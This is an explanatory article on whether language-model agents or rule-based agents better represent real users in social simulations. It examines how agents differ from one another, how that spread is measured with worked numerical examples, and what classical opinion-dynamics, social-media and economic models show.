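# Do language-model agents or rule-based agents better represent real users in social simulations?

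## The two kinds of simulated user and the claim in dispute

A social simulation is a computer model of a group of people, such as the users of a social media platform, the traders in a market or the residents of a city. Researchers use these models to study how individual choices add up to patterns that nobody chose, such as a segregated neighbourhood, a price bubble or a rumour that reaches millions, and to test changes that are hard to try on the real group. For example, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Can We Fix Social Media?* that observational data cannot show how public debate would have gone under a different feed algorithm, and that the major platforms have restricted researchers' access to their data. In a simulation, researchers can change the algorithm and run the model again.

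Many of these simulations are agent-based models. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, break such a model into agents, which stand for individuals and carry their own attributes; an environment; and the interactions among them. The modeller specifies how a single agent responds to what it meets, and the computer repeats that step for every agent, many times over. In the notation of Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, the step for agent *i* is

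*sᵢ*(*t*+1) = *f*( *sᵢ*(*t*), *mᵢ*(*t*), *e*(*t*), *θ* )

where *sᵢ* is the agent's state (its age, its opinion, whether it has caught a disease), *mᵢ* is whatever reaches it from its neighbours, *e* is the environment and *θ* is a set of parameters that the modeller chooses or fits to data. Nobody programs the group pattern. It arises from the repetition, or it fails to. When it does arise, the modeller has found one mechanism sufficient to produce it, and other mechanisms might have done so too, a limit that Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, stress in their review of the field.

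The two kinds of simulated user differ in what goes into *f*.

### One decision, written twice

Take a user who opens a feed and may or may not repost a message in it.

A rule-based agent, or classical agent, settles the matter by an explicit rule or equation that the modeller wrote. A very bare version appears in *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015), where three parameters make up the whole user: the probability of writing a new message, the probability of forwarding a given message in the feed, and the length of the feed. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, use a slightly richer rule. An active agent posts something new with probability 0.5. Otherwise it reposts one message from its feed, and each message's chance of selection is proportional to its "engagement",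 a number for how appealing it looks to users. Leaving aside the intervention that the study goes on to test, this gives

P(repost message *m*) = 0.5 × engagement of *m* ÷ total engagement of the feed.

If a feed holds three messages with engagement 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent reposts them with probability 30%, 15% and 5%, and half the time it ignores them and writes its own message. The intervention is a prompt that blocks some reposts and may teach an agent to select by quality instead of engagement. Agents can therefore differ because of their histories, but the model has no agent types, and any two agents with the same feed and history have the same odds.

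A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT runs on one. For each decision, the simulation sends the model a written description of the situation. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, use this method to simulate reposting. Their description starts with a persona, the text that tells the model which person to act as. Their printed example is a married 32-year-old woman from California with a graduate degree and a high income, a data analyst who likes wine tasting and podcasts, and a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden. The persona also lists the people and groups she loves and those she hates. The description then gives a feed of ten posts, five from accounts she follows and five picked by an algorithm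 that favours users of the opposing party. It ends with the allowed actions: repost one of the ten, share a news headline from a database, or do nothing. The model returns a choice and the simulation carries it out. After a repost, the simulation also shows the model the original author's biography and asks whether to follow that account.

The modeller never writes down a probability of reposting in this procedure, but the agent still has one. Chopra and colleagues asked a language model yes-or-no questions about staying at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. They treat each answer as a draw from a distribution with an unknown probability *p*, which they estimate by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the yeses. Both kinds of agent can therefore be described by their probability of acting in a given situation. The modeller of a rule-based agent sets that probability directly,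 whereas the modeller of a language-model agent changes the wording of the prompt and has to run the model to find out how the probability changed. Michailidis and Santos describe how an opinion that a classical model would store as a number between −1 and 1 becomes a sentence such as "You strongly believe in X." The modeller cannot set how strongly the model will act on that sentence. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) raises this as a general doubt about replacing classical models. Because the language model is a black box, it is unclear whether the agents carry out the behaviour that the modeller meant to describe.

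The base model is the language model that drives an agent, as distinct from the persona. Michailidis and Santos used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for all 500 of their users. Larooij and Törnberg, whose platform that set-up comes from, used the same model for all users in their main analysis. Using one base model throughout is common practice, according to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026). All the users in such a simulation therefore share one decision-making mechanism, much as Jahn and colleagues' users share one rule. Apart from chance, differences between the language-model users can come only from the text in the persona, the feed and, if the agent has one, its memory of past events.

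### From Schelling to simulated millions

The method goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1971 models showed households with fairly mild preferences about their neighbours sorting themselves into sharply segregated areas. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a model in which agents with different eyesight and metabolisms gathered sugar on a grid, and wealth became unequally distributed. Agent-based modelling grew through the 1990s and early 2000s, then stalled from about 2010. According to Larooij and Törnberg's review, it stalled because social scientists doubted that "if-then" rules could represent human behaviour, critics complained that modellers based the rules on their own intuition, and newer methods made better use of the data that had become abundant.

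In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated a small virtual town with 25 agents that ran on ChatGPT, each with a one-paragraph description of its occupation and relationships. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations, and several turned up at the right time. A conventional game would have needed a script for each character. However, the researchers wanted to create believable characters for interactive software, and the 25 agents did not represent any real population.

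Later platforms do make that claim, and for far larger populations. *SocioVerse* (2025) draws on a pool of 10 million real users. *ABSClaw* (2026) reports simulations of up to 25 million agents with personas, places and social ties drawn from real-world data, and *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) is larger still. At this scale, a language model does not necessarily simulate each person separately. *SocioVerse* recommends a hybrid population, with classical rules for marginal users who have little influence. Chopra and colleagues simulated the 8.4 million residents of New York City by questioning the model only about "archetypes", combinations of characteristics such as age and sex, and then drawing each resident's action from the odds for the matching archetype. This takes far less computing, but residents of the same archetype in the same situation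 have the same odds and differ only by chance, as the classical reposters do.

### The argument for language-model agents

The case for preferring language-model agents as stand-ins for real users often rests on heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between the members of a population in how they behave. In its strong form it runs:

1. Rule-based agents are indistinguishable from one another.
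2. Language-model agents differ from one another as real people do.
3. A simulation represents a population better, and supports better conclusions, when its individuals differ as real ones do.

Therefore language-model agents are the better stand-ins for real users.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated stock traders, opens with a milder version of the whole argument. Li, Wan and colleagues write that handcrafted rules limit the system's heterogeneity by restricting what agents can perceive and decide, while prompting increases it by giving agents diverse personalities. They conclude that simulations with language models come closer to complex real systems. Most other authors make only part of this argument, usually in weaker words.

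"Indistinguishable" is stronger than anything the advocates have published about rule-based agents. In this literature the word tends to mean something else. Larooij and Törnberg's review applies it to machine text that readers cannot tell from human text, and a thousand agents could each pass that test while all behaving like the same human. The harshest published criticism of rules is probably in *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* (2024), a survey which criticises agent-based modelling for "insufficient description of individual heterogeneity". But it accepts that large datasets can help a classical model give agents different personalities and behaviour patterns, though the model becomes more complex and hard to update. Gao and colleagues hold that rules capture only certain aspects of heterogeneity, and that the difficulty of choosing and calibrating many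 parameters pushes modellers to oversimplify. In the same passage they count the capacity for varied rules and parameters among the distinctive strengths of agent-based simulation. Li, Wan and colleagues later credit the classical market models with "explicit heterogeneity", which is hard to reconcile with their opening paragraph.

Critics often pair this complaint with a different one, that the rules are too simple. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) calls agents with if-then rules "overly simplified". Chopra and colleagues object that simplistic rules miss the nuanced, adaptive way in which people decide. Larooij and Törnberg, in their platform study, object that such rules cannot represent reasoning, interpretation or dialogue. These objections may all be true, but they don't show that the agents are alike. In the repost example, a modeller can give each user a personal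 probability, such as 0.02 for one and 0.7 for another, so that very simple users differ a great deal. Conversely, a thousand copies of one persona on one base model would be articulate but identical except for chance variation. So evidence that language-model agents reason or converse better than rule-based agents does not show that they better represent the differences between users.

The sources are more confident in claiming that language-model agents do differ from one another. Gao and colleagues credit language models with a powerful capability to simulate heterogeneous agents, through prompts or further training, although they also call getting a model to play different roles a significant challenge. Michailidis and Santos say that personas allow "very granular heterogeneity". *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a move from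 simple rule-based agents to "silicon subjects" whose behaviour depends on their demographic description, but cautions that such agents may vary less than humans. These sources mostly claim that language models can produce differences among agents, whereas Premise 2 requires those differences to match the ones among real people in kind and in size.

Language-model agents can vary too little or too much. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that current agents tend to act as an "average persona", which leaves too little variety. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) accepts that simulated users grow alike and proposes learning a representation of each user to condition the simulator. This amounts to a conditional version of premise 2, that the agents will differ properly once they have better information about whom they represent.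 In Michailidis and Santos's simulation, agents with full political personas differed too much by party. They formed almost no ties across party lines, whereas the Twitter data cited in the paper put partisan cross-following at 20–33%. A modeller who wanted a realistic network might have done better with a crude rule set to the right percentage.

Li, Wan and colleagues partly tested their paper's opening claim. They created 32 agents, one for every combination of four psychological tendencies and two starting styles, trading on price patterns or on company accounts. The agents traded five real stocks at 2024 prices and could switch styles every ten trading days. For each tendency, the researchers compared the 16 agents whose persona included it with the 16 whose persona did not, and they repeated this with four base models. Six of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.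 On all four models, agents with a loss-averse persona stuck to their style after returns worsened more than the others did. Herding made a significant difference on only one model, as did sensitivity to the other style's better returns, and sensitivity to mispriced stocks made none on any. The study compared the agents' behavior with financial theory, not the records of actual traders, and the base models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer models. They do show that agents given different personas don't necessarily behave differently.

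*From Who They Are to How They Act* (2026) states the third premise most plainly, arguing that the value of these models for studying social media depends on agents reproducing the heterogeneity of real users. It finds that existing applications fall short because agents with diverse identities mostly write posts and neglect reposting, commenting and staying silent, which make up much of what real users do. The paper therefore accepts premise 3 but rejects premise 2 for agents that have only an identity. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023) had earlier called for models that better capture individual variance among people.

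In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) reject a related assumption that they find behind most current work, that sufficiently human-like agents in a network will produce realistic collective behaviour. They argue that the collective result may depend more on what the platform shows to whom, the order in which agents act, and which actions the rules reward.

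Classical modellers also raise an older objection, that agents are meant to be simple. Few people took Schelling's households for lifelike, and their simplicity made it possible to see why the neighbourhoods divided. Critics reply that the model made segregation look natural by leaving out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole districts. Giving the households richer and more varied personalities would not by itself have fixed either omission.

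## What it means for simulated users to be distinguishable

Calling simulated users "indistinguishable" can deny them any of four properties:

- heterogeneity: the users differ from one another in lasting ways;
- matching spread: behaviour varies as widely in the simulated population as in the real one, and in the same pattern;
- individual fidelity: each agent behaves like the particular person it stands for;
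- passing for human: an observer cannot tell a simulated user from a person.

A simulation can have one of these without the others. For example, the top row shows the probabilities that four real users repost a typical message. All four simulations below match the average, 0.35, exactly.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Copies | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
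| Near-copies | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Muted | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

If the copies share one persona that writes excellent posts, they pass for human but fail on everything else. The near-copies differ, but far too little, and Dan, who reposts the most in real life, reposts the least in the simulation. The shuffled agents have the right spread but are matched to the wrong people. The muted agents rank everyone correctly and correlate perfectly with the real users, so they would get a perfect score on a common measure of individual fidelity, yet they have only a fifth of the real spread. The last three populations could consist of rule-based agents that never write a sentence, and any observer would immediately recognize those agents as simulated.

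The properties partly depend on each other. Agents that matched each person's probability exactly would also reproduce the spread and differ wherever the real people did.

The shuffled row is based on a point about surveys in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026): randomly reassigning predicted answers among respondents preserves the average and the distribution but breaks the link between each prediction and the person it was made for. They also saw this in practice when further training on people's earlier answers raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level. The question-specific individual differences that the model recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer.

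Few studies would reveal whether their simulated users are distinguishable. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers. Even those six averaged an error or agreement score over all answers, and a simulation in which everybody is the same can score well on such a measure. Predicting that each participant would give the average answer of the others beat the language model in all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* found a similar pattern in 21 social simulations. All 14 that had human data for comparison checked the average, but only 9 checked the variance.

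### Agents that could swap places

The complaint that rule-based users are all alike can be stated precisely as a claim that they are exchangeable. Two agents are exchangeable if they could swap followers, feeds and starting opinions without changing the probability of anything the model produces. Agents that share the update rule *f* and its parameters *θ* are exchangeable, but giving each agent its own *θᵢ* normally makes them distinguishable. A persona works like a *θᵢ* because it stays with the agent in a swap. Jahn and colleagues' reposters are exchangeable, and so are a thousand language-model agents with the same persona and base model.

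Exchangeable agents can still behave differently, because the same rule can produce different behaviour when their neighbours differ. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) works through the voter model, in which every agent holds one of two opinions, black or white. At each step the computer picks an agent at random, and that agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Suppose there are three agents, one white and two black, and each is a neighbour of the other two. If the computer picks the white agent, it will turn black, because both its neighbours are black. If the computer picks a black agent, it has an even chance of turning white, because only one of its two neighbours is white.

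When every agent is in contact with every other, their positions in the network are interchangeable too. The modeller then only has to count the black agents. For three agents, each black or white, this reduces the eight possible configurations to four. On an asymmetric network, it matters which agent is in which position. *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012) describes the limiting case, in which the network has no such symmetry and the modeller has to follow every agent.

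Differences between users can come from disposition or from history. If two agents receive the same feed and the same memories, only differences of disposition remain. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) produced differences that came almost entirely from history. They placed ten agents on a grid, all running on Meta's Llama 2 with no personality and no memories, and let them move around and send messages to anyone nearby. On a Myers-Briggs personality test, nine of the ten began as the same type. After 100 steps the group had split into five types, and clusters of agents had developed their own hashtags and imaginary landmarks, such as a cave and a hill. The language model also picks its words partly at random, so some of this drift would probably have happened even if the agents had never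 met. At the start, only its number and coordinates set the tenth agent apart from the others, which suggests that even a label in the prompt can slightly affect an agent's disposition.

The distinction between temperament and network position matters when a simulation tests an intervention. If ten accounts spread most of a rumour because of their position in the network, banning them may achieve little, since whoever takes over that position will do the same. The ban is more likely to work if they spread it because of their temperament.

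Random variation can also look like heterogeneity among agents. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, had 22 copies of one language model drive simulated cars on a ring road, with identical instructions, speeds and spacing. The cars' speed choices kept diverging at each decision, and stop-and-go waves formed. The paper's title calls this heterogeneity, but drivers can choose different speeds at each moment without differing in any lasting way. Showing a lasting difference would require evidence that the same cars repeatedly tend to be the fast ones.

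### The share of variance that lies between users

The law of total variance separates lasting differences from chance. Let *Y* be 1 if a randomly chosen user posts on a given day and 0 if not, and let *pᵢ* be user *i*'s own probability of posting. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var(*pᵢ*) + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The first term is the variance between users, and the second is the chance variation within each user. Dividing the first term by the total gives the share of variance between users, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation.

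Suppose two populations of 100 users each have an average posting probability of 0.1. In population A, every user has a probability of 0.1. In population B, ten users have a probability of 0.91 and ninety have 0.01.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Between users | 0 | 0.0729 |
| Within users | 0.09 | 0.0171 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share between users | 0% | 81% |

For B, the between-user part is 0.1 × (0.91 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.1)² = 0.0729.

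The totals agree because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. One-day data on single users therefore can't separate the two populations, however much of it is collected, and A's identical users will show the right spread of behaviour on any such test. The difference is obvious over a month, when everyone in A posts about three times, while ten users in B post about 27 times each and write 91% of all posts. A simulation of how content spreads would need to account for this difference.

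Estimating the share thus requires observing the same users more than once. The share equals the correlation between two observations of the same user, which is 0 in A and 0.81 in B. Ahn and colleagues used data from 2,058 people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance around each question's average answer, 61% was stable and 39% was noise. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 55 were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A simulated user with a single personal setting, such as a general level of activity, would fail to reproduce most of the stable variance.

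The share of variation that lies between personas can be too low or too high. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight language models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 personas. One model, MiniMax-M2-Her, wrote the most varied texts by the paper's measure of complexity, but only 17% of the variation in linguistic features lay between personas, and the rest was among texts by the same persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores, and repeat conversations under identical conditions for about 7%. Those personas were steadier than the people in Ahn and colleagues' data, though the figures are not strictly comparable. *Stable Personas* also set how strongly each persona would express its trait, and setting those levels further apart raises the share by itself.

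### What the share misses

Two populations can have the same average posting rate and the same between-user share of variance and still be quite different. Suppose one population has 100 users, of whom 50 post on any given day with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.7. In a second population of 100, 8 users never post, 8 post every day and 84 post with probability 0.5. Both have an average of 0.5 and a between-user share of 16%, but only the second contains anyone who posts every day.

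A distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, detects this. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift in the users' probabilities that would turn one population into the other. It is 0.216 for this pair and 0.162 for A and B. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used it on a repeated game in which players cooperate with their network neighbours or defect. They compared individual cooperation rates among people and language-model agents, and added a baseline of identical agents that all cooperated at the average human rate. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the identical agents were closer to the humans (0.074) than the language-model agents were (0.091). When the links changed every round, the language-model agents were closer (0.109,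 against 0.126 for the identical agents).

Such distances need to be read alongside the averages. The distance of 0.091 equals the gap between average cooperation among humans (0.405) and agents (0.314), so the agents' lower cooperation overall can account for all of it. The baseline matched the human average by construction. On a grid with changing links, the averages differed by only 0.054, but the distance was 0.136. The agents there were too alike, with a standard deviation of 0.047 compared with 0.209 for people. Replacing a fifth of them with agents that tossed a coin cut the distance to 0.095, although this did not model any participant more accurately.

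Simulated users may also match the real distribution of each behaviour but combine the behaviours in unrealistic ways. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and asked them 15 attitude questions. They measured how closely the answers were related by computing an effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was 9.7 for real people, and 5.0 and 5.3 for the two language models. A few of a synthetic respondent's opinions therefore predict the rest better than a real person's would.

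To check how well simulated users represent people with extreme traits, Xiao and colleagues measure coverage, the proportion of real people whose answers to a 44-question personality test are close to those of at least one simulated person. Most of the models they tested produced a few clusters of personas near the human centre and none at the extremes. Coverage can also be low when personas vary in ways that real people don't. MiniMax-M2-Her's personality answers were more complex than the human ones, but its coverage was only 0.06 because nearly all of its personas fell outside the region where people are.

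Re-identification uses everything a user writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* trained a classifier on posts and comments by agents with 43 personas and five base models. From a single text, it identified the right persona 33% of the time, against 2% by chance, so the agents were recognisable as individuals. It identified the right base model 92% of the time. That task is easier because there are only five models to choose from, but another test also suggests that the model affects the text more than the persona does. When the researchers averaged the texts of each pairing of persona and model, the most similar other pairing was usually the same model with a different persona. These scores show only that agents differ from one another, and the same test would have to be run on real accounts to judge whether they differ as much as real users do.

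### Too much difference, and the wrong kind

Running a simulation on several base models easily makes its users less alike, but the added differences may not match any in the real population. In the same study's networks of four models, the base model explained 32% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and the persona explained 6%.

Personas can also influence simulated answers too strongly. Suchecki and Florès described each respondent by 31 attributes, including age, country and personal values. These attributes predicted 19% of the variance in real people's answers. In the models' answers, they predicted variation equal to 47% of that human variance for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the question was whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, the persona-driven variation alone was 1.2 times the entire human variation.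 Yet nearly 80% of Gemini's respondents, and more of GPT-5-mini's, said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with a third of real people. A single simulated population can thus be too varied on one question and too uniform on another, and an average over questions would hide both errors.

The attributes that best predicted answers also differed between people and models. Country was the best predictor of whether real people felt personally responsible for climate change, while for both models it was whether the persona cared about nature, the attribute closest in meaning to the question. The portion of the answers that the attributes could not predict was 0.81 for people but only 0.15 to 0.26 for the models, and asking GPT-5-mini the question repeatedly restored little of the missing unpredictability.

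Xiao and colleagues report a similar exaggeration in personality. In the models that followed their personas most closely, personas described as high and low on a trait differed by more than six standard deviations. Ordinary group differences in personality are usually below half a standard deviation, but these personas were high or low by design, so a fairer comparison is with the top and bottom thirds of people on any bell-shaped trait, who would differ by about four. The models still exaggerated the difference by that standard, and the most extreme reached nearly fourteen.

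Such exaggerated differences can mislead as badly as missing ones. Someone testing a campaign message with these agents would probably overestimate how differently the target groups respond, and would miss most of the disagreement within each group.

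## How much individual difference rule-based models can hold

Rule-based agents really are indistinguishable in some well-known models. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues published one of them in 2000, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*. It is a bounded-confidence model, in which people take notice only of opinions already fairly close to their own, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) treats it as one of the two canonical models of this kind. Every agent holds an opinion *x* between 0 and 1. At each step the computer picks two agents, *i* and *j*, at random. If the gap between their opinions is smaller than a threshold *ε*, the confidence bound, each moves a fraction *μ* of the way towards the other:

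*xᵢ* becomes *xᵢ* + *μ*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*), and *xⱼ* becomes *xⱼ* + *μ*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*).

If the gap is larger, nothing happens.

Suppose Eva, whose opinion is 0.4, meets Finn, whose opinion is 0.6, and *μ* is 0.5. With *ε* = 0.15, the gap of 0.2 is too wide, so both keep their opinions. With *ε* = 0.3, Eva moves up to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and Finn moves down to 0.5.

*Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) points out that *ε* and *μ* are the same for everybody in the original model. Eva and Finn hold different opinions but are exchangeable, so premise 1 holds.

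Agents can also have their own numbers. If Eva has *ε* = 0.15 and *μ* = 0.5, and Finn has *ε* = 0.3 and *μ* = 0.25, then when they meet, Eva stays at 0.4 and Finn moves to 0.55, so their average opinion falls from 0.5 to 0.475. If they swap opinions before meeting, Eva stays at 0.6 and Finn moves from 0.4 to 0.45, so the average rises to 0.525. The result now depends on which agent holds which opinion, so two numbers per agent are enough to make premise 1 false as a claim about rule-based models in general.

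Modellers came up with this idea without language models. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues soon extended their own model to agents with different thresholds in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*. By 2007 the two cases had standard names, which the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* gives as "homogeneous" if all the thresholds are equal and "heterogeneous" otherwise. *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024) proved that in the heterogeneous case, too, every agent's opinion settles with probability one.

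Researchers built agent-based models partly to represent differences between individuals. Epstein and Axtell complained in their 1996 book on Sugarscape that social scientists tended to suppress these differences, for example by letting one "representative agent" stand for all the households in an economy. Their own agents differed from one another from the start. Sugarscape is still a reference case, and *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of classical models rebuilt with language-model agents.

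### A small difference that changes the outcome

Giving agents different parameters can change how the whole group behaves. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, fixed *μ* at 0.5 and simulated 1,000 agents whose opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1. The agents ended in four large clusters when all had a bound of 0.11, and in two when all had 0.22. A uniform population needs a bound of about 0.27 to reach consensus. But when half the agents had 0.11 and half had 0.22, all but a few at the extremes ended in one cluster.

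Both the open-minded and the closed-minded agents contribute to this. Two big clusters form on either side of the middle. Open-minded agents in the centre would soon join one or the other, but closed-minded agents there stay where they are because the clusters' opinions are too far from their own to influence them. The small group that remains in the centre can still influence open-minded agents on both sides, who drift inwards and slowly pull their closed-minded neighbours along.

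The average bound in the mixed population is only 0.165, so a modeller who gave everyone the average would wrongly predict lasting division. Lorenz found the same effect in the other canonical model, by Hegselmann and Krause, in which all agents simultaneously move to the average of the opinions within their bound. He also found that mixing bounds creates a risk that the whole group will drift to a consensus near one end of the scale.

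Lorenz invented his two types to study a mechanism. To represent real users, a modeller has to get the differences from somewhere.

### User types from surveys and platform data

Murdock, Carley and Yağan (2024), in *An agent-based model of cross-platform information diffusion and moderation*, simulated 1,000 Twitter users. They took the users' habits from earlier surveys and studies of platform data, and sorted the users into four levels of activity. For each level, the table gives a user's probability of writing a post during a five-minute session and the probabilities of reacting to each post they read.

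| Activity | Share of users | Post | Repost | Reply | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Low | 25% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Very low | 50% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Users also log in at different rates, from ten times a day to once a month. A highly active user who logs in ten times a day has 300 times as many sessions as a very inactive one who logs in monthly, and reposts 40 times as often per post read. If their feeds were equally full, the highly active user would repost about 12,000 times as often overall.

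Agents also differ in their network position. In the follower networks that Murdock and colleagues generated, the median user had 5 followers and the most popular had 908. About 31% of follow links were mutual, within the 22% to 38% range that earlier studies found on Twitter.

Across 100 simulated fortnights, the most active quarter of simulated users produced 93% of the content, compared with 97% in a survey-based study of American adults. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activity levels were inputs to the model. Murdock and colleagues say that the repost, reply and quote probabilities also directly affect the mix of content. Even so, only 6.5% of the simulated content was original posts, compared with 15% in the real data they cite.

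The chains of reposts and replies are a better test, because no single parameter sets their size. Murdock and colleagues compared the simulated chains with more than 40 million tweets about two American elections and the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* ruling on abortion. As on the real platform, most posts drew no response and a few drew a great many. The reply chains closely matched the real distribution, but the simulation produced too few medium-sized repost chains. The earlier *An Agent-Based Model of Reddit Interactions and Moderation* (Murdock, Carley and Yağan, 2023) also gave users their own probabilities of posting, voting and commenting. The researchers checked that model against over 100,000 posts and 800,000 comments.

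When a model sorts users into types, two users with the same activity level and login rate have the same odds of reposting what they read, however different the people behind them. Modellers who build agents from real data can also lose differences by grouping people too coarsely. Sittar, Češnovar and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset to Support Agent-Based Modeling of Online Interactions*, condensed about a million Reddit posts and comments into 54 agents, each representing a group of similar users.

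### Rules estimated from individual records

If a platform records each user's choices, a modeller can estimate a separate rule for each user. In *Massive cross-platform simulations of online social networks*, Murić, Tregubov and colleagues (2020) derived agents from this kind of observational data, and each agent decided based on its own history, its neighbours and its surroundings.

A common tool is the discrete choice model, an equation for the probability that a person picks one option over others. Gao and colleagues mention its use for simulating how pedestrians walk. For a user who either reposts a message or ignores it, a simple version is

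P(repost) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*aᵢ* + *bᵢz*)))

where *z* is 1 if the message favours the user's own party and 0 if not. The number *aᵢ* sets how readily user *i* reposts anything, and *bᵢ* sets how much partisanship matters to them. A user with *a* = −4 and *b* = 3 reposts 2% of other messages but 27% of friendly ones. One with *a* = −2 and *b* = 0 reposts 12% of both. These two users share an equation, yet they differ in what moves them as well as in how active they are.

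Individual probabilities are hard to estimate because most people leave short records. Suppose the average user reposts 10% of messages, and the modeller has seen ten decisions by each of two users. One never reposted and the other did so five times. Simple counting gives them probabilities of 0 and 0.5, which exaggerates the difference between them because part of it is luck. Statisticians usually pull such estimates towards the average. If the average counts as much as 20 further observations, the estimates become 2/30, or 0.07, and 7/30, or 0.23. These tend to be more accurate for each person, but across a population they vary less than the real users do, like the muted agents in the earlier example. The modeller can restore the spread by drawing each agent's value at random from the range consistent with that user's data, but this makes the values somewhat less accurate for each person.

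### Agents that learn

Agents may also come to differ through experience. In Murdock and colleagues' model, a user's trust in a claim, from 0 to 1, starts at the level in the first post they see about it. After each later post, the new level is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the level in the post. If two users have identical settings but their first posts carried trust of 1 and 0, it takes 14 posts to halve the gap between them, even if they read exactly the same posts from then on.

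Learning does not always make agents differ, though. In the largest model in this section, every agent learns the same lesson from the same public figures, so the population stays as uniform as it was.

### A copy of the Austrian population

A synthetic population is a set of artificial people whose characteristics add up to the totals in official statistics. The totals usually come in separate tables, so the modeller has to work out how the characteristics combine. Suppose a census reports that a district of 100 adults has 60 young and 40 old people, and that 30 of the 100 own a car, but not how many of the young own one. A national survey of another 100 adults found:

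| | Car | No car |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 | 20 |
| Old | 50 | 20 |

A standard method, iterative proportional fitting, scales the rows to add up to 60 and 40, then the columns to add up to 30 and 70, and repeats both steps until all the totals match. The result is 10 young people with a car and 50 without, and 20 old people with a car and 20 without. The computer then creates 100 people to match. The method guarantees the totals, but it takes the link between age and car ownership entirely from the survey. If young people in this district need a car to get to work, the method will give cars to the wrong residents.

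Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) had a simpler task in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, because they took the number of agents of each kind from census and business records. Their model of Austria has one agent for every resident, 4,729,215 economically active and 4,130,385 inactive, along with the country's firms in 62 industries. Employed people earn the wages of their industry, unemployed people receive a fraction of their former wage, investors live off dividends, and inactive people receive social benefits. Firms hire, borrow and set prices, and when a firm goes bankrupt, its workers and suppliers lose income.

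The researchers tested the model's forecasts by starting it from the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019. They ran it 500 times from each starting point and compared the average of the runs with what happened over the next three years. Compared with a standard statistical model of eight linked economic series, its GDP forecast errors were 13% larger one quarter ahead and 49% smaller twelve quarters ahead, but neither difference was statistically significant. It also forecast GDP about as well as a model of the type central banks use and a simple formula that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. Its GDP errors ranged from 2% smaller than the formula's to 6% larger, depending on how far ahead it forecast.

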